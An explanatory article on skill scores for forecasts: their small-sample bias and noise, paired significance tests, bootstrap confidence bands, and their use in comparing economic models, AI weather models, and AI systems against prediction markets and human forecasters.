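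Wheatcroft also simulated forecasts of yes-or-no events. For each event, he drew a random probability between 0 and 1 for each of two forecasters, then chose one of the two at random as the true probability, so the forecasters were equally good on average. Skill scores based on the Brier and logarithmic scores were biased in finite samples, while the score difference showed no bias. The bias of the Brier skill score in this set-up works out at about −7% with 20 forecasts and −1.3% with 100.

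The bias is usually smaller when both forecasts do badly on the same cases. For independent cases it is roughly

−(1 − skill) × (v_R² − ρ v_F v_R) / N

where v_F and v_R are the standard deviations of the forecast's and the reference's penalties, each divided by its mean, and ρ is the correlation between the penalties. In Wheatcroft's first example, v_R² is 2 and ρ is 0, which gives −2/N. If ρ were 0.9, the bias would be only a tenth as large.

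Luck is a bigger problem than bias. In Wheatcroft's first example, with two equally good forecasters, the skill scores would vary this much from sample to sample:

| Cases | Expected skill score | Middle 90% of skill scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −11% | −112% to 53% |
| 100 | −2% | −39% to 28% |
| 1,000 | −0.2% | −11% to 10% |

Evaluating forecasts of rare events takes especially large samples. Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino, in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*, find that establishing skill for infrequent events takes a few hundred forecasts. Suppose an event happens on 5% of days, and a forecaster correctly gives it a 2% chance on nine days out of ten and a 32% chance on the tenth. The expected skill score against climatology is 17%, but the expected score difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 400 independent forecasts, containing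 about 20 events. Even then, an evaluator who requires a gain of two standard errors has only about an even chance of detecting the skill.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Economists usually check whether a difference in accuracy could be due to luck with a test that Diebold and Mariano (1991) proposed in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*. The test works with many ways of penalizing forecast errors, and it allows the errors to be correlated over time and between the two forecasts.

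The test takes the score difference in each case, d, and divides the average difference by an estimate of its standard error:

DM = mean of d / √(V/N)

If successive differences are independent, V equals the variance of d. When the two forecasts have the same expected penalty and the sample is large, a result beyond about ±2 occurs roughly 5% of the time. Researchers conventionally call such a result statistically significant.

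In the five-event example, the score differences are 0.32, 0.15, 0.07, 0.35 and −0.28. Their mean is 0.122 and its standard error is about 0.113, so the ratio of the mean to its standard error is 1.08. With only five cases, a ratio at least this far from zero would occur about a third of the time even if the two forecasts were equally accurate. The skill score of 44% is therefore very weak evidence that the forecaster is better than the reference.

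Comparing the forecasts case by case removes much of the noise, because some cases are hard for every forecaster. Suppose two models' average penalties each have a standard error of 0.010, and the correlation between their penalties is 0.9. The standard error of the difference would be 0.014 if the averages were independent, but it is 0.0045 once the correlation is included. A gain of 0.012 is therefore 2.7 standard errors instead of 0.8.

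In *Comparing Forecast Skill*, DelSole and Tippett (2014) show that some commonly used tests ignore this correlation, which biases them towards finding no difference in skill. The bias is substantial for typical seasonal forecasts. DelSole warns that standard tests may have missed some real improvements in models.

In *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, Briggs and Ruppert describe a paired test for yes-or-no forecasts that uses only the cases in which one forecast was right and the other wrong. Finley's forecasts differed from a constant forecast of "no tornado" only in his 100 tornado warnings, of which 28 were right and 72 were wrong. If the two forecasts were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, the chance of a split this uneven would be less than 1 in 10,000. This calculation treats the warnings as independent, but one storm system can produce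 tornadoes in several districts.

### Forecasts that succeed or fail together

Score differences are often correlated over time as well. Suppose a forecaster predicts inflation three months ahead, every month. A price shock in March can spoil the December forecast for March, the January forecast for April and the February forecast for May. The Diebold–Mariano test allows for this by adding covariances to the variance:

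V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_{h−1})

Here γ₀ is the variance of the score differences, γ_k is the covariance between differences k periods apart, and h is the forecast horizon in periods. Positive covariances increase the standard error. If the correlation between successive differences is 0.6 and decays geometrically as the lag increases, the standard error is about twice as large as it would be for independent differences, so 400 forecasts provide about as much evidence as 100 independent ones.

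The covariances are hard to estimate from a short record. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), which compares forecasts of Canadian unemployment and inflation, uses a standard correction for small samples. It multiplies the test statistic by

√((N + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/N) / N)

For 60 monthly forecasts made 12 months ahead, this reduces the statistic by about 19%. But the estimate of V can be badly wrong. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that it can often be negative for forecasts several periods ahead, which a true variance cannot be.

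*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) finds that the test of whether two forecasts are equally accurate can be seriously misleading when their score differences are strongly correlated over time. The problem arose when the researchers used squared error to compare an inflation model with two naive benchmarks. A poor reference can make similar errors for long stretches, so even a long record may contain little independent evidence. Since skill scores often use naive references, evaluators should check how quickly the correlation fades before relying on the test.

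A forecast's advantage can also grow or shrink over time, and Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that this inflates the estimate of V. The test then rarely finds a difference between forecasts that are equally accurate on average, but it can also be less likely to detect a real difference.

### Intervals for many skill scores

A significance test doesn't show how large the improvement might be. A confidence interval for the skill score does, but most studies report many skill scores. Comparing two models for three variables at eight lead times, for example, gives 24 skill scores. If each has a valid 90% interval and the sampling errors are independent, the chance that all 24 intervals contain the true values is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%.

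Pohle and colleagues therefore construct bands, which are sets of intervals meant to contain all the true skill scores together with a chosen probability. Their method is a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Put the penalties in a table with a row for each date and a column for each combination of model, variable, lead time and place. Calculate the skill scores from the column averages.
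2. Draw blocks of consecutive rows at random, with replacement, and join them until the new table is as long as the original. Cut off any extra rows.
3. Calculate all the skill scores again from the new table.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, and find the standard deviation of each skill score across the new tables.
5. Add and subtract a multiple of this standard deviation from each original skill score. Use a multiple large enough for the whole set of intervals.

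Drawing blocks preserves most of the correlation between neighbouring dates, and drawing whole rows preserves the correlation between columns. Pohle and colleagues suggest a block length of about three times the fourth root of the number of dates, with the root rounded down. This gives blocks of 9 for 116 quarters and 12 for 365 days. They also recommend trying other lengths.

They offer two ways to choose the multiple in the last step. One is the Bonferroni method, which divides the permitted chance of error equally among the intervals. For a 90% band with 24 skill scores, each interval is allowed a 10%/24, or about 0.4%, chance of missing its true value. The chance that at least one interval misses can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays within 10%. The multiple is 1.64 for one skill score, 2.50 for eight, 2.87 for 24 and 3.66 for 400, so the bands widen quite slowly as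 the number of scores grows.

The sup-t method accounts for the correlation between the skill scores. In each resampled table, it finds the skill score that moved furthest from its original value, measured in standard deviations. The multiple is the value that these largest movements stay below in 90% of the tables. If the 24 skill scores tend to rise and fall together, it is less likely that at least one will fall outside its band, so a smaller multiple is enough. When the correlation between each pair of skill scores is 0.6, Bonferroni bands can be more than 10% wider than sup-t bands. At a correlation of 0.3, they are about 3% wider.

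Pohle and colleagues recommend Bonferroni bands for data collected over time, although sup-t bands are in theory better for large samples because they are no wider than necessary. The bootstrap tends to underestimate the variance when the penalties are correlated over time, and the extra width of the Bonferroni bands partly makes up for this.

The bands were tested in simulations with equally accurate models. The table shows how often the nominal 90% intervals for 24 skill scores all contained their true values. The correlation is between a model's penalties on successive dates.

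| Method | 100 dates, no correlation | 400 dates, no correlation | 100 dates, correlation of 0.6 | 400 dates, correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals, resampling single dates | 26% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate intervals, resampling blocks | 16% | 25% | 9% | 16% |
| Sup-t band, resampling blocks | 76% | 85% | 56% | 74% |
| Bonferroni band, resampling blocks | 81% | 89% | 62% | 81% |

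The bands are much better than separate intervals, but they are too narrow when the record is short and the correlation is strong. With 100 dates and a correlation of 0.6, even the interval for a single skill score contained the true value only 78% of the time. For 399 skill scores, the Bonferroni band contained all the true values only 45% of the time.

### Economic models with changing parameters

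Pohle and colleagues first used their bands to compare two versions of a model that forecasts US economic growth, inflation and the federal funds rate, the central bank's main interest rate. The reference version keeps the relationships between these variables and the size of the shocks to them constant, while the other lets both change over time. The test covered 116 quarters from 1991 to 2019, with forecasts up to eight quarters ahead.

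Over all variables and lead times, the changing model had an estimated skill of 1.8% for forecasts of the mean and 6.2% for probabilistic forecasts. The 90% intervals were −14.4% to 18% and −2.3% to 14.7%. Neither overall result was therefore statistically significant, but the gains were much clearer at short lead times:

| Forecast | Estimated skill | 90% band |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, all variables, one quarter ahead | 13.4% | 0.3% to 26.5% |
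| Probabilistic, all variables, one quarter ahead | about 15% | 5.6% to 23.8% |
| Probabilistic, growth, one quarter ahead | 4.9% | −3.9% to 13.7% |
| Probabilistic, federal funds rate, one quarter ahead | 33.2% | 16.3% to 50.2% |

For probabilistic forecasts of all three variables together, the band stayed above zero for the first three quarters. The overall figure doesn't show this because it sums the penalties for all eight lead times. Errors usually grow with lead time, so the distant quarters probably contributed most to the total.

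Allowing for correlation over time roughly doubled the width of the separate intervals for these probabilistic forecasts, and the joint bands were considerably wider still. Even the joint bands may be too narrow, because the sample has only 116 dates and forecasts for overlapping periods tend to do badly together. The intervals performed poorly in the simulations with similarly short, correlated records. The result for the federal funds rate would hold even with a much wider band, but the lower limit for the mean forecasts is only 0.3%, so a slightly wider band would include zero.

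### AI and physics-based weather forecasts

The second study compared forecasts of temperature two metres above the ground in Europe during 2022. It used ECMWF's physics-based ensemble as the reference for Pangu-Weather, an AI model. Pangu-Weather gives a single forecast without probabilities, so the researchers added them in two ways. One was to run the model from many slightly different starting conditions. The other was to apply EasyUQ, a statistical method that learns from past forecasts and outcomes how to turn a single forecast into a distribution.

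Pangu-Weather with EasyUQ was significantly better than ECMWF's ensemble on the CRPS up to about 100 hours ahead and significantly worse beyond about 150 hours, with no clear difference in between. The version of Pangu-Weather with varied starting conditions was competitive with the ensemble only for the first 24 hours, and even then it wasn't significantly better.

Some of the early lead may come from EasyUQ rather than from the AI model. EasyUQ was fitted separately at each place, so it could correct local errors. The reference, ECMWF's operational ensemble, did not get the same statistical treatment. The largest gains were along coasts and in mountains, where local errors are often large. Treating the ensemble the same way would make it easier to tell how much of the difference came from the AI model.

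The researchers also mapped the skill at 35,200 grid points. Their theory assumes many more dates than skill scores, but they had only a year of forecasts, so they treat the maps as exploratory. The maps can suggest where to look for differences, but they can't establish that the AI forecasts were better at a particular place.

Two skill scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, and overlooking this is another common source of mistakes. Suppose two models' skill scores are 3 points apart and have independent standard errors of 1 point each. Their 90% intervals each extend 1.64 points either side, so they overlap slightly. But the standard error of the difference is only 1.41 points, so any difference above 2.3 points, including this one, is significant at the 10% level. Pohle and colleagues advise calculating the skill of one model directly against the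 other, which also makes use of the pairing.

### Significance and importance

A statistically significant improvement can be too small to matter. Suppose the standard deviation of the score difference across cases is half the reference's average penalty. A skill score of 15% is then two standard errors above zero with about 44 independent cases, and a skill score of 1% is equally significant with 10,000.

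Statistical significance also depends on which question is tested, as Finley's tornado forecasts show. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, found that the odds of a warning were about 45 times as high when a tornado occurred (28 to 23) as when none did (72 to 2,680). The logarithm of this ratio was 3.81, with a standard error of 0.31, so Finley's warnings were clearly related to the tornadoes. Yet he made significantly more errors than someone who never forecast a tornado would have made. Stephenson cautions that significant skill doesn't imply that the forecasts are useful to any particular person.

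A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two forecasts are equally good. The interval for the economic model's mean forecasts ran from a 14.4% loss to an 18% gain, which is consistent with an important difference in either direction. It helps to decide in advance how large a gain would justify switching models. If the threshold is 5%, the interval for probabilistic forecasts one quarter ahead lies entirely above it, while the overall interval of −2.3% to 14.7% includes values on both sides.

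Planning the sample size in advance also helps. *Detecting improvements in forecast correlation skill* estimated the chance of detecting an improvement in the correlation between seasonal temperature forecasts and observations. Its examples suggested using about 40 years of hindcasts, which are forecasts that a current model makes for past years.

### Errors that the interval leaves out

These intervals describe what could happen in other samples from similar conditions. *Forecast verification* warns that changes to models and observations can make past performance a poor guide to later forecasts. The economic study ended in 2019, so its intervals give little indication of how the models would have performed during the pandemic. The weather study resampled days from a single year, so it can't show how the results would differ in a year with unusual weather.

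Choosing a model after seeing its results causes a different error. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, none of them better than the reference, and each skill score has an independent standard error of 5 percentage points. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 9%. At that score, a 90% interval calculated for that version alone would run from about 1% to 18%, wrongly excluding zero. A Bonferroni correction for all 20 versions would widen this interval to about −5% to 23%, but only if the developer counted every version they had tried. Testing the chosen version on new cases avoids the problem, as long as the developer doesn't keep changing the model and retesting it on those cases.

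## What do skill scores show about people and AI systems that forecast world events?

The question "Will OpenAI file for a stock market listing before March 15, 2026?" comes up only once, so it has no long-run frequency of its own. Questions about world events also differ greatly in difficulty. Some are almost settled by the time anyone forecasts them, while others are close to a coin toss. But many have a public forecast that can serve as a reference, such as one from a crowd of forecasters or from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens. A contract that pays $1 and trades at 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%.

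Suppose 30% of the questions in a test resolve "yes", and a forecaster's Brier score is 0.12.

| Reference | Its Brier score | Forecaster's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of 30% | 0.21 | 43% |
| Market price | 0.10 | −20% |

Skill against the base rate means that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, whereas skill against the market would mean knowing something that the traders did not. The market itself has 52% skill against the base rate, and so does anyone who copies its prices.

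The base rate also depends on how the questions are worded. If someone rewrote a random half of them in the negative, such as "Will OpenAI *not* file?", the share of "yes" outcomes would move to about 50% and the base rate's Brier score would rise to 0.25. A forecaster who reversed their probabilities for the rewritten questions would still score 0.12, but their skill against the base rate would rise from 43% to 52%. Their skill against the market would stay at −20%, because the market's probabilities would reverse too.

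A market price adjusts for difficulty question by question, which a single base rate can't do. Market and crowd forecasts also seem to be fairly well calibrated. A study of about a million resolved questions on four platforms found that the forecasts generally matched how often events happened, with systematic bias in some important areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). To be hard to beat, a market also needs good discrimination, since a correct base rate is calibrated too.

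### Skill against the base rate

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from the US prediction market Kalshi. Nel gave five AI models 300 questions that closed in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. The reference forecast was a constant 40%, the share of these questions that resolved "yes".

Nobody knew that share in advance, but a constant forecast of 42%, the share of questions that resolved "yes" in the full collection of 1,531, would have scored less than 0.001 worse. The full collection goes back to 2021 and includes the test questions.

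The last column below follows from Nel's tables of forecasts and outcomes.

| Model | Brier score | Skill | Correct yes-or-no answers | Correct if a probability above 50% means "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.227 | 6% | 69% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.339 | −41% | 64% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.346 | −44% | 66% | 52% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.347 | −45% | 67% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.433 | −80% | 65% | 41% |

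Nel concludes that all five models are overconfident and that extra reasoning made GPT-5.2's calibration worse. The last two columns suggest another explanation for the very low scores. Each model was asked to answer "yes" or "no" and state its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a probability below 50% only once, yet 65% of its answers were right. It must have answered "no" to many questions while giving "yes" a high probability, so it was probably reporting its confidence in whichever answer it gave. A model that is 90% sure of "no" should write 10. If it writes 90 and the event doesn't happen, its penalty is 0.81 instead of 0.01.

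If GPT-5.2's numbers were its confidence in its own answers, Nel's error rates imply a Brier score of about 0.25 and a skill score of about −3%. That is still no better than the base rate, but much better than −80%. The other three models with negative scores show the same mismatch between answers and probabilities to a lesser degree, while Claude's mostly agree.

Claude's positive score is weak evidence too. Its gain over the base rate is 0.014, only about one standard error. The questions also came from 13 categories with different base rates, such as 21% for elections and 60% for companies. A forecast that gave every question its category's rate would have scored 0.224, slightly better than Claude. This comparison somewhat favors the category forecast, because its rates come from the outcomes and some categories have only a few questions. But it shows that a forecast can beat the overall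 base rate with very little information about each question.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, ran a larger test that September, with 3,000 questions from another prediction market, Polymarket. Six models gave a probability for each question after seeing only the question itself. About half the questions had resolved by the end of 2024, and the rest resolved after June 2025. On the later questions, the reference scored 0.216 and four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a skill of 11% to 15%. The larger of two Qwen models scored 0.210, which was not clearly different from the reference, and the smaller scored 0.234, which was significantly worse.

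This reference is also calculated from the outcomes, as the actual share of "yes" in each period. With about 1,500 questions per period, the advantage from fitting chance variation is tiny. But someone forecasting in advance would have had to guess whether the earlier rate would continue.

Li and colleagues describe the later questions as coming after the models' training cutoffs, but that is true of only one of the four Claude models, Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.6's training data, for example, ran to January 2026, so it could have included some of the answers. But Opus 4.1 had the best score, so any leaked answers don't seem to have helped the others much. A bigger limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they didn't compare the models with Polymarket's prices. A model with 15% skill against the base rate could still be much less accurate than the market.

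### Gains over the market

*Foresight Arena* is a public contest in which AI agents forecast Polymarket questions. Its "Alpha Score" is the score difference with the market as the reference. If b is the market's probability, p the agent's and y the outcome, the gain on one question is

(b − y)² − (p − y)²

An agent that copies the price always gets zero. As Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, point out, the score is proper, like other score differences. (An agent with enough money could still make the reference worse by trading in a thin market, though the contest favours heavily traded questions.)

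They also work out how many predictions it takes to detect a small gain. Multiplying out the squares gives

b² − p² − 2y(b − p)

Only y is random. If the event's true probability is q, the variance of y is q(1 − q), so the variance of the gain is

4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

Bolder disagreement with the market therefore makes the result noisier. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, the number of predictions needed is

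(1.645 + 0.842)² × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)² / gain²

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the normal distribution, one for the 5% level and one for the 80% chance. When q is 50% and the typical disagreement is 15 percentage points, the formula gives about 0.139/gain².

| True average gain in Brier score | Predictions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

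These figures are sensitive to the assumed disagreement. On questions where the market is off by 10 points, an agent that always knows the true probability has an expected gain of 0.01 and needs only about 620 predictions. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but several questions about the same election would not be.

The contest is running, but all the results in the paper are simulated, and names such as "claude-opus-4-5" are only labels for artificial forecasters. Three of these forecasters based their probabilities on the true ones, so they had a real advantage over the market. After about 350 predictions each, none had a statistically significant gain. The largest gain was 0.0049, with a standard error of 0.0036. An advantage that small could easily go undetected on a real leaderboard of this size.

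In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed 230 Polymarket events from March to May 2026 and asked 12 AI models for forecasts on several dates during each one. With research tools, the models could search news articles published up to the forecast date. Many events had more than two possible outcomes, so the researchers used Brier's original version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.546.

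| Reference | Its Brier score | GPT-5.6 Sol's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 29% |
| Market price | 0.498 | −10% |

The researchers also report the average logarithmic gain over the market, which was negative for all 12 models. GPT-5.6 Sol's was −0.104 in natural logarithms, which means that it typically gave the actual outcome about 10% less probability than the market did. Without research tools or notes from earlier dates, its gain was −0.422, or about 34% less probability. (The calculation treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. This avoids infinite penalties but makes the score very slightly improper, because a forecaster loses nothing by lowering a tiny probability to zero.)

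### When the market price was recorded

A comparison with a market is fair only if the price and the forecast are from the same time. Suppose a benchmark records a price of 40% at noon, news then moves the market to 70%, and an agent copies the new price in the evening. If 70% is correct, the agent's expected gain over the recorded price is (0.4 − 0.7)², or 0.09. If this happened on one question in ten, the agent would gain 0.009 on average without adding anything to the market's forecast.

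*Foresight Arena* avoids this by using the price at the forecast deadline as its reference. Agents may look up the price first, and the standard agent makes its forecasts in the last ten minutes before the deadline, so a positive gain means that the agent improved on a price it could see. *Forecast-Dojo* hides the prices, so its models have to reach their probabilities independently. Its reference is the average price over the day of the forecast, which means that a model may have read news published after some of those prices were recorded. The traders, however, could use information that was missing from the news archive.

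The market's lead also grew as the events unfolded. In the first third of an event, the 12 models with research tools but no saved notes had an average Brier score of 0.670, against 0.597 for the market. In the last third, the scores were 0.606 and 0.438. The models improved, but the market improved more, so the models' skill against the market fell from −12% to −38%.

Skill scores also depend on which events are included. To exclude trivial questions, Ye and colleagues removed events for which the market had typically given the correct outcome a probability above about 95%. This removed some of the market's best forecasts and none of its confident mistakes, but the market still beat every model.

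### A "Brier skill score" without a reference forecast

*FutureSim* uses the name "Brier skill score" for something else. Its questions have no list of possible answers, so agents have to name the outcomes themselves. For each question, the score is

1 − Σ(p(o) − 1{o = y})²

The sum covers every answer the agent names, plus the correct answer y if the agent didn't name it. An agent that names no answers has a penalty of 1 and a score of 0. One that puts all its probability on a wrong answer scores −1. If an agent gives 40% to the correct answer and 30% to each of two wrong ones, it scores 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 0.46.

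Zero is therefore the score for abstaining, not for matching the accuracy of a base rate, a market or any other forecast. On a question with two possible answers, an agent that gave each 50% would score 0.5 by this formula, but 0 on an ordinary skill score that used a base rate of 50% as the reference.

In the benchmark's main test, which had 330 questions about events from January to March 2026, GPT 5.5 scored highest, and the open-weight models scored below zero in their standard set-ups. Unanswered questions count as zero, so those models would have scored higher by answering no questions. An agent can also raise its average by skipping questions where its expected score is negative. Qwen3.6 Plus answered only 37% of the questions. The scores can't show whether any agent would have beaten a simple forecast.

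### AI systems against expert forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI systems with people in a series of contests called FutureEval. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and many AI bots answered the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus chose a team of ten bots by their results on other questions, so luck on these 99 didn't affect the choice. It combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

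The head-to-head score for a question that resolves "yes" is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

This is a logarithmic score difference with the professionals as the reference, so a negative score means that the bots did worse. If all the questions had been yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did.

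| Contest | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

In spring 2026, the one-sided p-value was 0.247. If the teams had been equally good, the professionals would have led by at least as much as they did about a quarter of the time. The bots had narrowed the gap since the previous year, but the contest didn't show which team was better.

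*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller difference, −0.26, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The two-sided p-value for the spring result would be about 0.49. The change between the two contests was not significant either (p = 0.784). Individual bots also moved up the rankings. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

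The summer score is closer to zero but less certain. Its p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in the spring, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −6.6 to 6.0. The summer interval therefore includes larger advantages for the professionals than the spring interval does.

As with the economic models, finding "no significant difference" doesn't show that accuracy is equal. Given the spring contest's standard error, a true gap would have to be about 5 points for a two-sided test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To have the same chance of detecting a 1.25-point gap, the test would need about 1,650 similar questions instead of 99.

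To show that two teams are practically equal, an evaluator must decide in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit. With a limit of 5 points in either direction, the spring result would just pass and the summer result would fail, while with a limit of 2 points both would fail. Metaculus warns against calling the spring result a tie.

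The result also depends on whether the size of each win counts. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, a split at least that uneven would have occurred only about 1% of the time. So the professionals were probably more likely to win a given question, though their average lead could easily be due to chance.

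### ForecastBench and the copying problem

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Not everyone answers the same questions, so the benchmark adjusts Brier scores for difficulty. The basic model is

penalty = forecaster's effect + question's effect + chance

The question's effect is high if forecasters tend to do badly on it. Suppose the typical penalty is 0.05 on one set of questions and 0.25 on another. A forecaster who scores 0.06 on the easy set is 0.01 worse than typical, while one who scores 0.22 on the hard set is 0.03 better, although their raw penalty is much higher. Like the score difference, this method subtracts difficulty instead of dividing by it. It assumes that a forecaster's advantage is the same size on every question, which can't be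 quite right, because nobody can be 0.03 better than typical on questions where the typical penalty is 0.01.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. By November, Alexander (2026) had written in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top human performance on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and another Metaculus contest. Failing to find a difference can't establish parity, for the same reason as in FutureEval, though parity may well be the best reading of the ForecastBench results.

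Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes what the results measure. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are worth checking. One is that some of the benchmark's "market questions", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about databases and climate records. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations and risks with little data, and a lead on database and climate questions may not carry over to these.

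Its other objection is that the best systems may be copying market prices. In earlier results from the institute, according to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. Copying a good market is a sensible way to get accurate forecasts, and a system that does it could match superforecasters on those questions, but it would be much less useful where there is no market. Scoring each system against the price it saw would show whether it adds anything to that price, and hiding the prices would show how well it forecasts without them.
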